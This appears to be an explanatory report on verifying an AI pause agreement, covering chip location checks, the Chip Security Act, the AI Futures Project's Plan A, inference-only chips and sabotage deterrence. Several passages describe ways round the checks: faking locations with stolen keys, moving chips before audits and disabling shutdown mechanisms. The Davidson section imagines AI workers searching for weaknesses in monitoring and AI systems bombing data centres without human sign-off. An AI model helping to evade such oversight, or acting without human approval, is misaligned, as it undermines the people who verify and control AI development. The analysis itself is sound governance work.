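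Reber compared such features to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that would have let the US government listen to private calls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American group that campaigns for the Chip Security Act, replies that location software cannot read what a chip is computing and that companies would run the checks themselves. That is a reasonable defence of location checks, but it does not address Reber's main worry about kill switches. Someone who stole the signing key for usage licences could keep a violator's chips running, and disrupting the issuer could shut down chips in lawful use.

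Beijing has already held up most of the H200s it could have bought, and a foreign off-switch would give it another reason to prefer Chinese chips. China gets nothing in return for letting a seller shut off its chips, but it might accept this under an AI agreement if it had the same power over American chips.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check lets the authorities learn where a chip is but not stop it from working. In the version that is hardest to evade, a server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. This gives only a rough position. It would be hard to tell Hong Kong from the neighbouring mainland city of Shenzhen, because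 the extra distance adds only a fraction of a millisecond. Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key as the main weakness, since anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Support grew in November with the scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling. By 1 December, the leaders of both parties in the House wanted chip restrictions in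 the final defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Congress was still considering the Act on 4 December (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits would satisfy this requirement. Owners who knew roughly when auditors were coming could move chips beforehand, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

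PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises a Senate version that sets a 180-day deadline for location checks. It would then give officials a year to study stronger measures, including tamper protection and ways to verify what a chip is computing, and up to two more years to require them. If the law passed in December 2026, those measures might not take effect until the end of 2029. Even then, they would apply to chips exported or transferred after the deadline, so a chip that stayed where it was could escape them.

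Nvidia opposed these requirements until very recently, partly through its trade association. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In October, when MIT Technology Review asked about tracking, the company replied that recorded diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

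On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. The software was originally optional and uses security features already in the chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Some older chips can therefore report their location, although none can enforce a licence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also said it was open to government limits on exports to US adversaries, which The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* calls a notable shift.

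Location checks could still help investigators detect a breakout sooner. If 50,000 chips in Malaysia stopped replying in the same month, investigators would have a reason to look for a hidden cluster. The checks would add little against a state that violated the agreement openly, because inspectors would already know where its declared chips were.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, the United States and China would each put new data centres within the other's physical reach and give the other remote control over the chips. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would build in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. These messages are in effect very short usage licences. If one side broke the deal,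 the other would stop sending them and destroy the violator's data centres. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The planners deliberately chose countries near each side's rival. The United States could not easily defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could destroy the equipment as it withdrew, and China could do the same in Canada. The planners hope that both sides would expect this and that nobody would need to drop a bomb. They fear that if the sites were further from the rival, the two sides might fight over them or leave the chips intact.

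The added cost looks small compared with the cost of the data centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, estimates that verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion initially and later add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

Plan A would not reach all of the old stock, because its threat of destruction applies to computing power that the two countries add after the deal. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", which its rival could not threaten, in proportion to what it held before the deal. After the hundredfold growth that the plan expects by 2033, chips from before the deal would be only about 1 per cent of the total. Still, a state with 500,000 H100-equivalents in cold storage could match Grok 4 about a month after installing them.

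In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when both are sovereign states with their own interests. Either could demand concessions or change its position after an election.

### Davidson's objections and the planners' replies

Tom Davidson of Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but doubts that the threat of destruction would work. He thinks an intelligence explosion late in the plan might take only days, so a rival that needed several days to detect the breach could be too late. He also thinks that detecting a breach quickly and reliably would be very difficult, particularly if the violator had millions of AI workers looking for weaknesses in the monitoring, and he suggests that developers build AI models to refuse such work. The violator might also copy its model weights and research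 to a safe place just before the other side destroyed its data centres, and then start the next race with a large lead.

He then asks whether the rival could destroy the chips in time. A violator could prepare to disrupt the rival's armed forces, fly in troops to defend its data centres, and secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips beforehand. Keeping each country's military away from its own data centres would help. But the arrangement gets harder with a third power. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe alone. Each would have to trust the other to act, and China and Europe might break the deal together.

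Davidson worries most about whether the rival would act at all. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it expects retaliation, but Plan A depends on the rival striking even though it expects to lose its own data centres in return. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, the rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy. The political pressure against destroying them would be enormous.

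Destruction would also leave China further behind the United States. Davidson says the plan would give the United States 35 per cent of computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. In cold storage, the shares are 80 and 8 per cent. Carrying out the threat would therefore cut China's computing power from more than half of the American level to a tenth of it. If the United States broke the deal, China might prefer to keep its chips and race.

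The planners knew about the underlying danger, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. Their main answer to his worry about speed is to put data centres where only the rival can reach them. The cold storage is meant to make destruction bearable, because each side knows what it will have left. Even with both measures, a state might still be unwilling to destroy the data centres. Davidson proposes letting highly reliable AI systems bomb them after a violation without asking a human. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy a large part of the world economy.

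*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that false alarms are a bigger danger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, but whether a training run is dangerous depends on the judgement of experts who often disagree. The essay also criticises Plan A for setting out no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the discussion below it, the author adds that a country less dependent on AI chips might trigger the destruction simply to hurt its rival. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that even without one, the threat of destruction and openness about research would improve on the present situation.

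That is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but it does not show that a government would carry out the threat. Withholding "continue" messages seems easier to imagine than blowing up data centres, because a government that made a mistake could resume the messages. In the meantime, the government would probably still lose its own computing power, since the other side would withhold messages too.

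### Replacing chips that can train

The "hardwired pause" that Eichengreen and colleagues summarised would replace all chips that can train new models with chips that can only run approved models. The hardware would impose these limits from the start, so they would work without anyone detecting a breach or sending a signal.

Inference-only chips are hard to make because running a model takes mostly the same arithmetic as training one. Designers could build an approved model's weights permanently into the chip, but then its owner would have to buy a new chip for each new model. They could instead make the chip check that a model carries an approved signature, but that would bring back the risk of tampering. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that developers would need to start on early.

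They also describe a stopgap for existing chips, which is to limit the connections between them. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but give them only a slow link to the outside. Running a model needs little outside communication. At the speeds in the earlier deployment example, 128 chips would generate about 32,000 tokens per second, or roughly one megabit per second at four bytes per token. Training a model across many such groups requires them to exchange updates to the whole model. For 200 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would take 36 days over a link of about one megabit per second.

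A real limit would have to be looser, because users also send long prompts. Engineers can also reduce the data they exchange by compressing the corrections or sending them less often. In Rahman's simulation, slow links between small sites stretched about eight days of training to as much as two years, though groups of 128 would be slowed less than Rahman's groups of 16. The method could cover today's chips without modifying them, but only while inspectors are present. A state openly breaking the agreement could send the inspectors home and reconnect the cables, which would probably take weeks rather than years.

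Replacing the chips would be more permanent, but the old stock would last a long time. The table starts from 2.4 million H100-equivalents in China and assumes that Chinese factories could switch all their output to inference-only chips at once. The last column shows when the remaining stock would shrink to the size that a secret violator might hide.

| How old chips leave service | Time until half are gone | Time until 100,000 are left |
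|---|---|---|
| 10% fail each year | 6.6 years | 30 years |
| 30% fail each year | 1.9 years | 9 years |
| 390,000 swaps a year (China's expected output in 2026) | 3.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 390,000 swaps a year, and 10% fail | 2.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 million swaps a year, including imports | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |

Waiting for chips to wear out is clearly too slow, so states would have to destroy working chips and replace them with inference-only ones. The new chips would have to be designed first, which would probably take years. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, replacing China's chips would cost $75 billion. The world as a whole might replace its chips faster than China alone. The global stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so factories made around 13 million that year and at that rate could have replaced the entire stock in 18 months.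 But the stock will be much larger by the time anyone has an inference-only chip to sell.

Better training methods would work against the phase-out. If China swapped 390,000 chips a year, its stock of trainable chips would fall to one twenty-fourth of its current size after 5.9 years. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a given model would by then need about 650 times less computing, so a violator could train it 27 times faster than today. If restrictions on research held the gain to 25 per cent a year, training it would take about six times as long as today. A hardwired pause therefore needs limits on research as well, unless states can remove the old chips within a year or two.

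During the phase-out, a violator would still have every chip it had not yet handed over, and it would have a reason to hand over the worst ones first and to declare working chips broken. Inspectors would have to watch each chip being destroyed and match its serial number to the register. The scheme would not cover smuggled chips that never appeared in the register.

### Sabotage

States that had arranged none of this could still try to sabotage the violator's data centres. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that any state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to do this. Their examples range from covertly degrading a training run to bombing the data centre. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured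 destruction. Sabotage needs no cooperation from the violator and could work within days on chips of any age or make, if the attacker can find them. Covert damage might only delay a training run, because engineers can restart from the last saved copy. China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and either might respond to an attack on a data centre in its territory by striking the attacker's own data centres or armed forces. An attacker could also provoke such retaliation by mistaking a permitted training run for a breakout.
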